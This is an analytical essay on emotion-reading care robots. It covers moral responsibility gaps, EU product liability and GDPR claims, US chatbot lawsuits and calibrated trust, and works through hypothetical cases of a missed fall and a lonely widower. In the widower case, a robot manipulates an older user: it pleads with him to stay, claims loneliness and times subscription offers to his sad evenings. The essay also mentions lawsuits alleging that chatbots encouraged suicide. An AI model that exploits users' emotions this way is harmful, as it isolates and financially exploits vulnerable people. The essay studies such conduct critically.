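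The supplier of the face and voice software knew whose faces and voices it had used to train the software. It may not have known that anyone would use the software at the bedside of people with dementia, but it owed the maker an honest description of the training data. The supplier of the language model had no part in the harm, because Mrs Keller spoke no words for the model to analyse.

On these facts, the care home is the easiest party to blame. It knew that Mrs Keller could not reliably report pain. It did not know how often the robot missed distress, but it could have asked. It also controlled the rounds. With rounds, Mrs Keller would probably have waited at most two hours for help instead of all night.

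The night nurse knew which rooms had alerts, but she didn't know that Mrs Keller had fallen. She could have opened Mrs Keller's door, but her employer had told her to rely on the list, and responding to alerts left her little time for anything else.

Mrs Keller's daughter agreed to the robot, but she had no control over what happened at two in the morning. She knew that her mother goes quiet when she is in pain, and the home could have asked her how her mother shows pain and put the answer in the care plan. Torras worries that relatives will avoid their responsibilities once a robot provides the care. That might be a reason to criticise a daughter who stops visiting, but homes don't expect relatives to work the night shift.

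### Matthias's gap

Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility between a machine's makers and its users. The manual describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Matthias argues that machines that learn undermine the usual way of holding makers and operators responsible. Their behaviour changes during use, so no manual can describe it, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict it. Nobody can fairly be blamed if nobody has enough control over the machine. In one of his examples, an imagined improved version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves battery power, then gallops around the flat and injures a small child. Matthias thinks that society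 cannot do without learning machines, so it has to deal with a growing class of harms for which no one is responsible.

This argument fits Mrs Keller's robot poorly, because its face software learned from labelled images before the maker sold it and does not change in use. Anyone who had looked at the error rates of such software could have predicted that it would miss some residents in pain, though nobody could have predicted that it would misread this grimace on this night. Matthias rejects a similar reply in a footnote about lifts, because a statistic does not guarantee that a machine will avoid a particular error. That is a good excuse for an engineer accused of not foreseeing one grimace, but not for the care home, which needed exactly that statistic to decide whether to stop the rounds for every resident.

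Matthias also concedes, in another footnote, that a maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly warning of their dangers. Most of the case against Mrs Keller's robot is likewise that it was sold without proper warning.

His argument would be stronger if the robot learned on the ward. Suppose several nurses had answered alerts for Mrs Keller's grimace, found nothing wrong and tapped "false alarm", until the software stopped counting the grimace as distress. Friday's reading would then come from dozens of taps, each of them reasonable, that the maker never saw. Still, the maker decided to let the software learn from taps, and it could have limited how far they could lower a score.

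### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the gap Matthias describes is only one of several. There can be no one to blame for a mistake, no one to explain it, and no one responsible for preventing it.

| Gap | What is missing | On Mrs Keller's ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | The engineers could not foresee the reading, and the nurse could not see the fall |
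| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | The nurse can tell the daughter only that the list said "content" |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | If the town council runs the home, it depends on a private company for its explanation |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to act on it | A manager at the software supplier sincerely believes that care homes are the maker's concern |

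The gap in culpability predates machine learning, because large organisations have long caused harms in which so many people played a small part that nobody seems to be at fault. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI involves even more people, as well as software that its own developers cannot fully explain. Mrs Keller's daughter might reach the engineers and still not learn which feature of her mother's face produced the reading.

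Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways active responsibility can fail. Some people, like the supplier's manager, do not see that they have a duty. Others see it but lack the training to fulfil it or the strength to resist pressure. A nurse who feels uneasy about the list but is afraid to ignore it belongs in the second group.

When designers and operators can regularly avoid blame, they may have less reason to be careful. Victims may also be less likely to receive compensation, which is a matter for liability law, and people may look for a scapegoat.

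### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can include new kinds of machines.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect his view to that of the philosopher Peter Strawson, who held that our practices of holding each other responsible, such as resenting someone for an injury, determine who is responsible. Matthias assumes the reverse, that a person must meet the conditions of control and knowledge before others may blame her. If the practices come first, a responsibility gap can hardly arise, because people adapt them to whatever machines they live with.

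But people can blame the wrong person. Oimann and Tollon raise the case of a society that starts holding young children morally responsible. Strawson's defenders usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting. To decide whether the daughter's anger at the nurse is fitting, though, we have to ask what the nurse knew and could have done, which are the conditions that Tigard's approach was supposed to make less important.

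Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Oimann and Tollon also summarise, keeps the conditions and still finds no responsibility gap. He argues that a military commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk that it will do harm. Similarly, the care home could not make the robot read Mrs Keller correctly, but it could decide how much would depend on the reading.

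Kiener goes furthest, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. In his view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victims an answer, even if they did nothing wrong. He uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he had taken care.

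This holds even if a person's contribution was small. Friday's delay would not have happened without both the misreading and the missing rounds, so on Kiener's account the maker and the home each owe the daughter an answer, and neither owes less because the other contributed. He does not require a technical explanation. An engineer who cannot say why the network misread the grimace can still say how the company tested the network and why it chose the word "content".

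Mrs Keller's case supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view better than Matthias's or Tigard's. The home can be blamed because it knew enough and controlled enough, and the maker probably can be too. People fall short on explanation and prevention, because the nurse has nothing useful to tell the daughter and nobody thought it was their job to ask how a robot would read someone in pain.

Blame depends on the facts, however. Suppose the home had kept its rounds, the maker had tested the robot on older people and published its miss rate, and Mrs Keller had fallen ten minutes after the nurse looked in. Nobody would deserve blame for the two hours she then spent in pain. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would compare this to a bridge that collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution. The comparison is sound, but engineers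 have settled standards for bridges. Until there is an agreed limit on how many residents in pain a care robot may miss, its maker can call almost any precaution reasonable.

Nyholm, Lang and a colleague propose that the people and organisations involved in medical AI voluntarily take on some responsibility even when nobody is to blame. A robot's maker could promise to investigate every missed emergency and report the result to the family. Kiener would say the maker owes the family an answer even without a promise, but a written promise is easier to enforce.

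### The nurse as a crumple zone

Families and managers may nonetheless blame the nurse because she was there. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if that person barely controlled the system.

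Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank, and the operators, misled by the readings they did have, shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had put up with a faulty filter for weeks, and the designers had built a control room where operators couldn't see what was happening.

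The list on the nurse's phone hid Mrs Keller's pain in much the same way, and the nurse could check it only by leaving a resident who had an alert. The phone's log might later count against her, since it would show that she opened the list at 1.50 a.m. and did not go to Mrs Keller's room, but the robot's data would not show the managers' decision to end the rounds.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the press reported on the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could have learned of it only from patients who said they felt pain.

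Mrs Keller's nurse had even less warning than those technicians, but she is in a worse position. A delayed hip operation rarely makes the news, so the home may be the only one to investigate, even though it made the decision that mattered most.

Sometimes the person blamed for a machine's failure has also done something wrong. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, news coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who was probably watching a video. But the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

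The nurse would also deserve blame if the home had kept its rounds and she had skipped them, or if she had heard the fall and ignored it. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that the debate about responsibility gaps in medicine helps us understand obligations that health professionals had before they had AI tools. A nurse's duty to look at a patient who cannot speak for herself is surely one of these. The robot does not remove that duty, but an employer can make it impossible to fulfil. If a home wants to hold its nurses responsible for what the robots miss, it has to tell them how often a reading of "content" is wrong and give them time to do their rounds.

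### When someone chose the objective

Manipulation is much harder to excuse than misreading. Whoever gave the robot's software a sales target and Mr Brandt's mood scores may not have foreseen the late-night offers. But the company could discover them by comparing its sales with its customers' moods. It has a financial reason not to look, so its ignorance is a weaker defence.

Nobody at the maker wanted the robot to mistake Mrs Keller's pain for contentment, but people did choose how likely such errors would be. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made missed cancers highly improbable and accepted more false alarms in return. The maker of a care robot faces the same choice and may have good reason to accept more missed pain in return for fewer false alarms, since a nurse cannot answer a hundred of them a night. Nobody deserves blame for the trade-off itself,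 but whoever chose the balance should be able to explain it and should have told the home what it meant for a resident who suffers quietly.

Some errors fall between honest mistakes and deliberate ones. A maker might be slow to correct false "content" readings because cheerful charts help sell robots, or a home might be slow to report them because it likes showing the charts to relatives. Nobody chose any particular error, but somebody let errors continue because they were profitable, knowing that residents would be harmed. A single case would be hard to tell from an honest mistake, but a year of readings could reveal the pattern. If nearly all the mistakes make the home look good, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

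### What IEEE 7014 asks of designers

The engineering association IEEE offers designers guidance in its standard 7014-2024, which deals with the ethics of "emulated empathy", meaning machines that behave as if they understood or shared a person's feelings. The standard sets out a model of ethical considerations and practices for designing, creating and using systems that identify, quantify, respond to or simulate states such as emotions.

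This addresses the gap in active responsibility by making the effect on people part of the engineer's job. For Mrs Keller's robot, the engineers would ask before the first sale what happens when the robot wrongly reports that someone is content, and who would notice. An engineer who objects to a manager's choice of the word "content" could also cite a published standard.

IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. A care home could require this one in its purchase contract, which would give the maker a reason to follow it even when nothing has gone wrong.

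### Duties after the sale: Moxie

A robot maker's duties continue after the sale, especially if the robot needs the maker's servers to work. Moxie was a small blue robot with a large, expressive face, made by Embodied, a company in Pasadena, California. Ackerman's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, published before the launch, reported that Embodied designed it to support children's social, emotional and cognitive development. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* adds that the company had autistic children particularly in mind.

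Embodied, which made the Moxie robot, closed in December 2024 after a critical round of funding fell through. Moxie cost $799 and needed a cloud connection to work, so the robots would probably stop working within days. The company refused refunds to anyone who had bought a robot more than 30 days earlier, according to International Business Times' *Children Forced To Bid Farewell To Beloved AI Robot Friend* (2024). Gizmodo reported that it promised only to "try" to refund some recent orders. Parents also had to explain to their children why a beloved companion was, in effect, dying, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

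Embodied may not have been at fault for running out of money, since it did not control its lead investor's decision to withdraw. But it knew from the start that Moxie depended on the cloud and that young companies often fail. It controlled how much the robot could do without a connection, what buyers learned about this before they paid, and whether it had a plan for shutting down.

As well as a clear farewell, such a plan could include money set aside to run the servers for a few more months. It should also cover the facial expression data sent from the robots, which a failed company's creditors might want to sell. After the announcement, members of the technical team worked on OpenMoxie, software meant to let owners run the robot from a home computer. This was decent of them, but the software suits parents with technical skills, and a company can prepare such software far better while it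 still employs engineers.

The closure created a responsibility gap unrelated to machine learning. Everyone knew who owed the families an explanation and a proper ending, but a company without money or staff cannot provide much of either. In a care home, the same failure could be dangerous. If the maker of Mrs Keller's robot closed and its servers shut down one night, the nurse's phone would stay silent, just as it does when all the residents are asleep. The robot should send the phone a regular signal, and the phone should sound an alarm when the signal stops. The home also needs enough staff to resume rounds that night.

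## Legal liability for harm

Mrs Keller's daughter can ask several people to explain why her mother lay with a cracked hip for eight hours, but to get compensation she needs a legal ground for a claim. European law offers three main grounds, which differ in whom she can sue and what she has to prove.

| | Fault liability | Product liability | Data protection (Article 82 GDPR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
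| Possible defendants | Anyone who was careless | The maker and others in the supply chain | Whoever controls or processes the data |
| What the claimant must prove | Carelessness, injury and a causal link | A defect, damage and a causal link | A breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link |
| Psychological harm | Usually only a diagnosable illness | Only a medically recognised condition | Proven worry or anger can be enough |

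Fault liability comes from national law. The German civil code, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the EU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), requires anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health, freedom or property to pay for the damage. Under product liability, a maker must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger in a European Parliament debate this October. The comparison suits a robot whose battery catches fire, because investigators can examine both the battery and the burn. It fits less well when a robot misreads grief as calm, because no part is broken. The software may have performed exactly as it did in testing, and the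 cause of the error lies somewhere in a neural network. The injury is often psychological, and bereavement or illness could have caused it without the robot.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Each country has to write it into national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law-firm survey updated this August, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having done so. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

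Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. But a substantial update can bring an older robot under the new rules. For example, a maker might add overnight distress alerts to a robot it had sold only for conversation. If the maker did not foresee this change in its original risk assessment and the alerts create a new hazard, the robot legally counts as newly supplied on the day of the update.

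The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it is installed on the robot, run in the cloud or supplied by subscription, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A cloud service that the robot needs for one of its functions counts as a component if the maker controls it. The maker remains liable for defects that later updates or machine learning introduce.

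This closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap for compensation. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of his imagined galloping robot dog would probably have to compensate the injured child, even if nobody deserved blame.

An injured person can sue the robot's maker and the maker of a defective component, and can collect the full amount from either. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer and the maker's authorised representative are liable too. If there is no importer or representative, the injured person can sue the company that stores and ships the robot. A shop is liable only if it fails to name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. The maker cannot limit its liability in its terms of use, so any terms Mr Brandt accepted on the first day do not reduce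 his claim.

None of this helps victims if the liable companies are insolvent. The directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for such victims but does not require them to.

Compensation covers death, personal injury, damage to property other than the product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm if a doctor certifies a recognised condition that affects the person's general health and could need treatment. If a faulty update wipes Mr Brandt's photographs of his wife from his robot, he can claim the cost of recovering them, but if a free backup exists he has no legal loss to claim for. Compensation does not cover data used for professional purposes, which probably excludes the profile of Mrs Keller that her care home keeps. It does not cover leaks either, because the directive leaves privacy to other laws.

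The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. The court must also presume some things in her favour unless the maker disproves them:

| If the claimant shows that | the court presumes |
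| --- | --- |
| The maker failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | A defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely |

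The last presumption matters most for robots that read emotions. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI works, or even which of its features make it hard to explain.

### The claim for Mrs Keller's missed pain

Suppose a German care home bought Mrs Keller's robot in 2027, so that the new rules apply. The robot did not make her fall, so its maker is liable at most for the harm added by the delay. If doctors testify that the late operation caused complications, she can claim the cost of the extra treatment and care. If the operation went as well in the morning as it would have earlier, the only harm left to claim for is the extra hours of pain. The directive covers pain and suffering only to the extent that national law does. Freeman and colleagues report that the German draft allowed such claims, and a German court would probably treat avoidable hours of untreated pain as an injury.

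The defect is harder to prove. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the maker presented it, how people would foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. For a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. The maker sold the alerts and the list that labelled a woman with a broken hip "content", which would weaken its defence that it sold a companion rather than an alarm.

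Even if the court accepts the comparison with a smoke alarm, one missed grimace does not prove a defect, because there is no agreed limit on how many a care robot may miss. The daughter's lawyer would therefore do better to argue that the robot regularly misses quiet pain in older people, the group it was made for. The presumption of a defect after an obvious malfunction probably would not help, because a court is unlikely to call a plausible but wrong score an obvious malfunction.

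Disclosure of the maker's own tests might help a claimant prove a defect. If those tests show that the software misses most residents who suffer quietly, the claim is strong. But a maker that never ran such tests has no results to disclose, and the presumption against companies that withhold evidence covers only evidence they have. That maker would then be in a better position than one that tested its robot and recorded poor results. The AI Act should reduce this advantage from December 2027, when emotion recognition systems must meet its requirements on data and documentation. Breaking those rules could itself lead a court to presume a defect.

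Two of the maker's possible defences are weak. A warning in the manual that a "content" resident could be in pain would reduce the maker's moral blame, but in law a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker might also argue that science could not have revealed the defect when it sold the robot. Germany has kept this "development risk" defence, while Finland's draft law omits it. The defence is weak because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, and researchers had years earlier published reviews of how poorly faces reveal feelings.

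Causation is easier to prove, at least in this case, because the nurse would probably have come if the robot had sent an alert. The home's decision to end the rounds also contributed, but a third party's failings do not reduce what the maker owes Mrs Keller. The maker can then try to recover some of the money from the home under national law.

The daughter has to sue the care home for fault, because it did not make the robot. This is probably her best claim, since it does not depend on how the software works. Her evidence is the duty rosters, the instruction to stop the rounds and the home's failure to ask the maker about missed distress. If the two-hourly rounds had continued, staff would have found Mrs Keller within two hours instead of eight. A claim against the night nurse would probably fail, because she followed her employer's instructions.

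### The claim for Mr Brandt's depression

Suppose Mr Brandt's robot learns that he talks longest when he is sad. Over one winter it asks him to stay whenever he mentions his card club, tells him it gets lonely and offers him subscriptions late at night. By January he has stopped going to the club. In March his doctor diagnoses depression and refers him for therapy.

The diagnosis meets the directive's damage requirement. Without one, his claim would fail, because the directive does not cover loneliness, shame or wasted time. According to Freeman and colleagues, the Dutch draft law does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, so a Dutch claimant might have a slightly easier case.

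To show a defect, Mr Brandt would argue that the public is entitled to expect a companion robot for older people not to isolate them. The directive does not treat information as a product, so the maker could argue that the robot's words were only information, like the contents of a novel. The better answer is that his complaint is about software that, unlike a novel, timed its pleas to his mood. No court has yet decided where to draw the line between information and software in a machine that talks.

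Disclosure of the maker's records would considerably help a user who sues over harm from the robot. The records might show that the maker rewarded the software for longer conversations, or that the software used the user's mood scores to time its offers. The user could also point to Flourish, a wellness app that never pressured users to stay, although the existence of a better product does not in itself make the robot defective.

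A claimant could rely on the AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age. If a court treats that ban as a mandatory safety rule, it could presume that the robot was defective once the claimant proved a breach. But because the ban also depends on significant harm, proving the breach would require much of the same evidence as proving the defect directly.

If a widower claims that his robot made him depressed, the claim is most likely to fail on causation, because some widowers who live alone become depressed without a robot. Suppose that 10 in 100 such men develop depression in a year without the robot, and 15 in 100 do with it. The robot would be quite harmful, but 10 of the 15 depressed owners would have become depressed anyway, so the chance that it caused any one owner's depression is about one in three. The robot would have to double the risk, to 20 in 100, before it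 was as likely as not to be the cause.

The presumption about typical damage depends mainly on similar cases, and there are hardly any. The claimant would therefore have to rely on the presumption for complex cases, which requires him to show that the robot is a likely cause. His own history could be better evidence of this than statistics. A court might be persuaded if he was well and playing cards every week until the robot began to plead, and improved once his sister unplugged it. The robot's record of his mood would show when the decline began. A maker that deletes mood scores after 30 days protects his privacy but also destroys some of his best evidence.

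Depression can develop slowly, and Mr Brandt may not connect it with the robot for some time. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. His right to sue normally expires ten years after the robot reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge.

He could also sue the maker for fault. An internal message proposing to target sad customers would make that claim much easier, since German law covers intentional as well as negligent injury to health. German law also makes a company liable for culpably breaking a law meant to protect others, and the AI Act's ban may be such a law. But he would still have to prove, without the directive's presumptions, that the robot caused his depression.

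### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help with fault claims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality for damage caused by AI. It would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, even from a defendant that had not made the product.

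The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It published the formal notice of withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary.

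The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive makes little difference to Mrs Keller, because the evidence against her care home is on paper. It hurts people whose losses fall outside product liability. Suppose a hotel dismisses a receptionist because a robot wrongly reported that she was hostile to guests. The Product Liability Directive would not cover her lost wages, because it excludes purely economic damage. She would have to rely on employment, discrimination or data protection law, and might struggle to find out how the robot produced its report.

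In this October's debate, Socialist and Green MEPs asked for a new liability law. Stanciuc reports that the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her reply doesn't address liability, because the Act's rules and fines are meant to prevent harm and don't compensate the people harmed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind one AI system.

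### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for material and non-material damage from privacy breaches. Non-material damage is harm, such as distress, that involves no financial loss. The company that controlled or processed the data escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

The *Quirin Privatbank* case shows how ordinary such harm can be. An employee of a German bank sent a message rejecting a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person, a former colleague of the applicant, who forwarded it to him. The first court awarded him €1,000 for the disclosure, but the appeal court overturned the award because it did not regard humiliation as damage. According to heise's *Job application data breach*, the EU's Court of Justice then ruled that worry, anger or a sense of lost control can count as damage if the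 person proves that they felt it. A robot that sends a note about Mr Brandt's low mood to the wrong relative would expose its maker to much the same claim.

In a March 2026 judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU restated the conditions for compensation under the GDPR. Damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness, but a breach of the GDPR is not damage in itself. Losing control over personal data can count as damage even if nobody misuses the data. Someone who claims damage because they fear future misuse has to show that the fear is well founded.

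German courts have reached different results on GDPR claims for loss of control over personal data. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice held that loss of control is itself damage, in a case about a music service whose user data had appeared on the darknet (Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026)). In March 2026 a regional appeal court rejected a claim over unwanted marketing. It found no loss of control where the data were already public or there was no realistic risk of misuse, according to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026).

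If Lucy, the Eiliko user whose profile described her as isolated, lived in the EU, she would have a strong claim because a stranger could read intimate information about her that had never been public. An owner whose exposed conversations were all about the weather would have a weaker claim. The company might argue that only a security researcher had looked, but it would be hard to call fear of misuse unfounded when 13 million conversations had been accessible.

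The law on misreadings is less settled. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so storing a record that a woman was "angry" when she was in pain may breach it. The maker could argue that the record accurately states what its software estimated. That defence is stronger if the record labels the reading as an estimate and includes a confidence score.

The March judgment also helps visitors, because the Court held that people can claim for damage caused by a breach of their right to see their data. If Mr Brandt's sister asks the robot's maker what it holds about her and the company ignores her, she can seek compensation for any harm she proves, including harm from not knowing what data it holds. The company may refuse even a first request if it shows that she made it only to create grounds for compensation.

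Awards are usually too small to justify a lawsuit by one person. According to Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*, the EU's General Court awarded that sum to a scientist in October 2025 over a press release by the EU's anti-fraud office, but that was an unusual case against an EU body. Courts also cannot increase compensation to reflect the seriousness of a company's fault. A robot maker that knowingly left its customers' emotional profiles unprotected would owe each of them no more than one that made an honest mistake would owe for the same harm, so punishment has to come from regulators' fines.

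Pusztahelyi and Stefán (2022) argued in *Household Social Robots* that companion robots may endanger privacy even more than mental health, because they need so much data and encourage people to confide in them. They expected a future EU law on AI liability to cover non-material harm from privacy breaches, perhaps more generously than the GDPR does. The proposed law has since been withdrawn, so Article 82 of the GDPR remains the main remedy.

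### American chatbot cases

American cases have mostly concerned chatbots on screens, and the best known involve teenagers who died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. She was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She also accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

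The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeal court could test that reasoning. The decision therefore remains an early ruling by one trial judge, which other courts need not follow. Still, her distinction between design and ideas is close to the one Mr Brandt would need in Europe.

The chatbot case *Raine v. OpenAI* shows how companies can contest causation. The parents of a 16-year-old sued in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death, pointed to signs of risk from before he used the chatbot and said he had broken its terms of use. A robot maker would probably make the first two arguments about Mr Brandt. The third, about terms of use, would be weaker in the EU, where courts consider foreseeable misuse by groups such as children when deciding whether a product is safe.

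State attorneys general can sue companies for misleading or unfair business practices without proving what caused one person's illness. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies under consumer protection law, alleging that its chatbots endangered children. Such a suit can force a company to change its product's design even when no individual could win damages.

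Much of this would carry over to robots. A robot is clearly a product, though its maker could still claim free speech protection for its words. Emotion sensing could weaken the maker's defence, since a company whose robot recorded a user's despair for weeks would struggle to argue that it had no warning. But many American states restrict negligence claims for purely psychological harm. The teenagers' families were suing over deaths, whereas Mr Brandt has a diagnosis but no physical injury, so he could find it harder to sue in those states than in Europe.

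No court appears to have ruled on harm caused by a social robot that misread or exploited someone's emotions. In the nearest American robot case, the government acted in September 2025 against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys, because its app let another company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The toys are not known to read emotions, and nobody alleged that they had caused psychological harm.

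## When trust in such a robot is justified

A court can award Mrs Keller money for the hours she spent in pain only after the harm is done, but the people around a robot have to decide beforehand how far to trust it. The night nurse decides each time her phone shows an alert, and Mr Brandt decides whenever he starts telling his robot about his wife.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. Her example of reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to tell anybody the time. On Baier's account, trusting someone means letting them look after something we care about, giving them some freedom in how they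 do it, and expecting goodwill from them.

The nurse relies on the robot much as she relies on a smoke alarm. If it misses a grimace, it has failed, and she may be angry with whoever sold it. Mr Brandt has also told the robot things that could hurt him, and he expects nobody to use them against him. If the company times its offers to his worst evenings, it has betrayed him, even though he was naive about it.

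### The machine or the people behind it

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can trust the robot itself or only the people who make and run it. Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. In his view, trust requires someone or something that has feelings towards us or can answer for what it does, and software meets neither condition. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy machines draws attention away from the people who should answer for them.

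In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber stops questioning her rope. People can have this attitude toward objects, and can feel betrayed when the objects fail.

Nguyen's account of trust fits Mr Brandt, who by his second winter with the robot no longer wonders what happens to the things he tells it. Ryan is more helpful on whether he should have stopped wondering. The company controls how warmly the robot behaves, so whether his trust is justified depends on the company's interests, finances and security. In Danaher's example of robot betrayal, a robot closes its eyes while a camera goes on recording, but even there a designer decided where to put the camera.

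Reliance and trust also need different evidence. A year of correct alerts would justify relying on the robot for alerts, but it would show almost nothing about what the company will do with a year's records of Mr Brandt's moods.

### The reading, the purpose and the secret

Engineers use a looser definition. For John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. They group the grounds for trust under performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). For a robot that reads emotions, these grounds lead to three separate questions:

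| Trust in | The user's question | Evidence that would justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reading | Is it right about how I feel? | Error rates measured against people's own reports, in homes like this one |
| The purpose of the response | Does it act on the reading for my sake? | The goal that the company set for the software, and how the company earns its money |
| Confidentiality | Who else will find out? | What the robot stores and sends, and whether outsiders have managed to get in |

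Confidentiality belongs under process in Lee and See's scheme, because it concerns the principles that the trusted party keeps to.

A robot can deserve trust on one of these questions and not on another. Eiliko's service may have judged correctly that Lucy felt isolated, but a stranger could read what it had written about her. Accuracy is a reason to trust a robot less if its purpose is bad. For example, a robot that times its sales offers to evenings when its user is sad will sell more if it recognizes sadness accurately.

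Lee and See describe how people infer one ground for trust from another, for example by guessing the designer's intentions from how well a system performs. A kind voice may therefore make people more likely to believe a robot's distress score, and an accurate score may make them more likely to believe a promise of secrecy, though in neither case is the first good evidence for the second.

### Calibrated trust on the ward

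Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See give examples of damage from trust that exceeds those abilities, called overtrust, and from trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of using them.

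Suppose the leaflet for Mrs Keller's robot says that it "detects 80% of distress", and a carer takes this to mean that 80% of its alerts are right. For a resident who is distressed in 5% of checks, only about 30% are, as the earlier calculation showed. The carer can respond to an alert in three ways:

- She can tap her phone to make the robot play a recording of the daughter's voice, which soothes a distressed resident and disturbs a calm one to the same degree.
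- She can look in first, and comfort Mrs Keller if she needs it. This means leaving another resident, at a cost of a quarter of what comforting Mrs Keller is worth.
- She can do nothing.

If comforting a distressed resident counts as +1 and disturbing a calm one as −1, then 135 alerts add up as follows:

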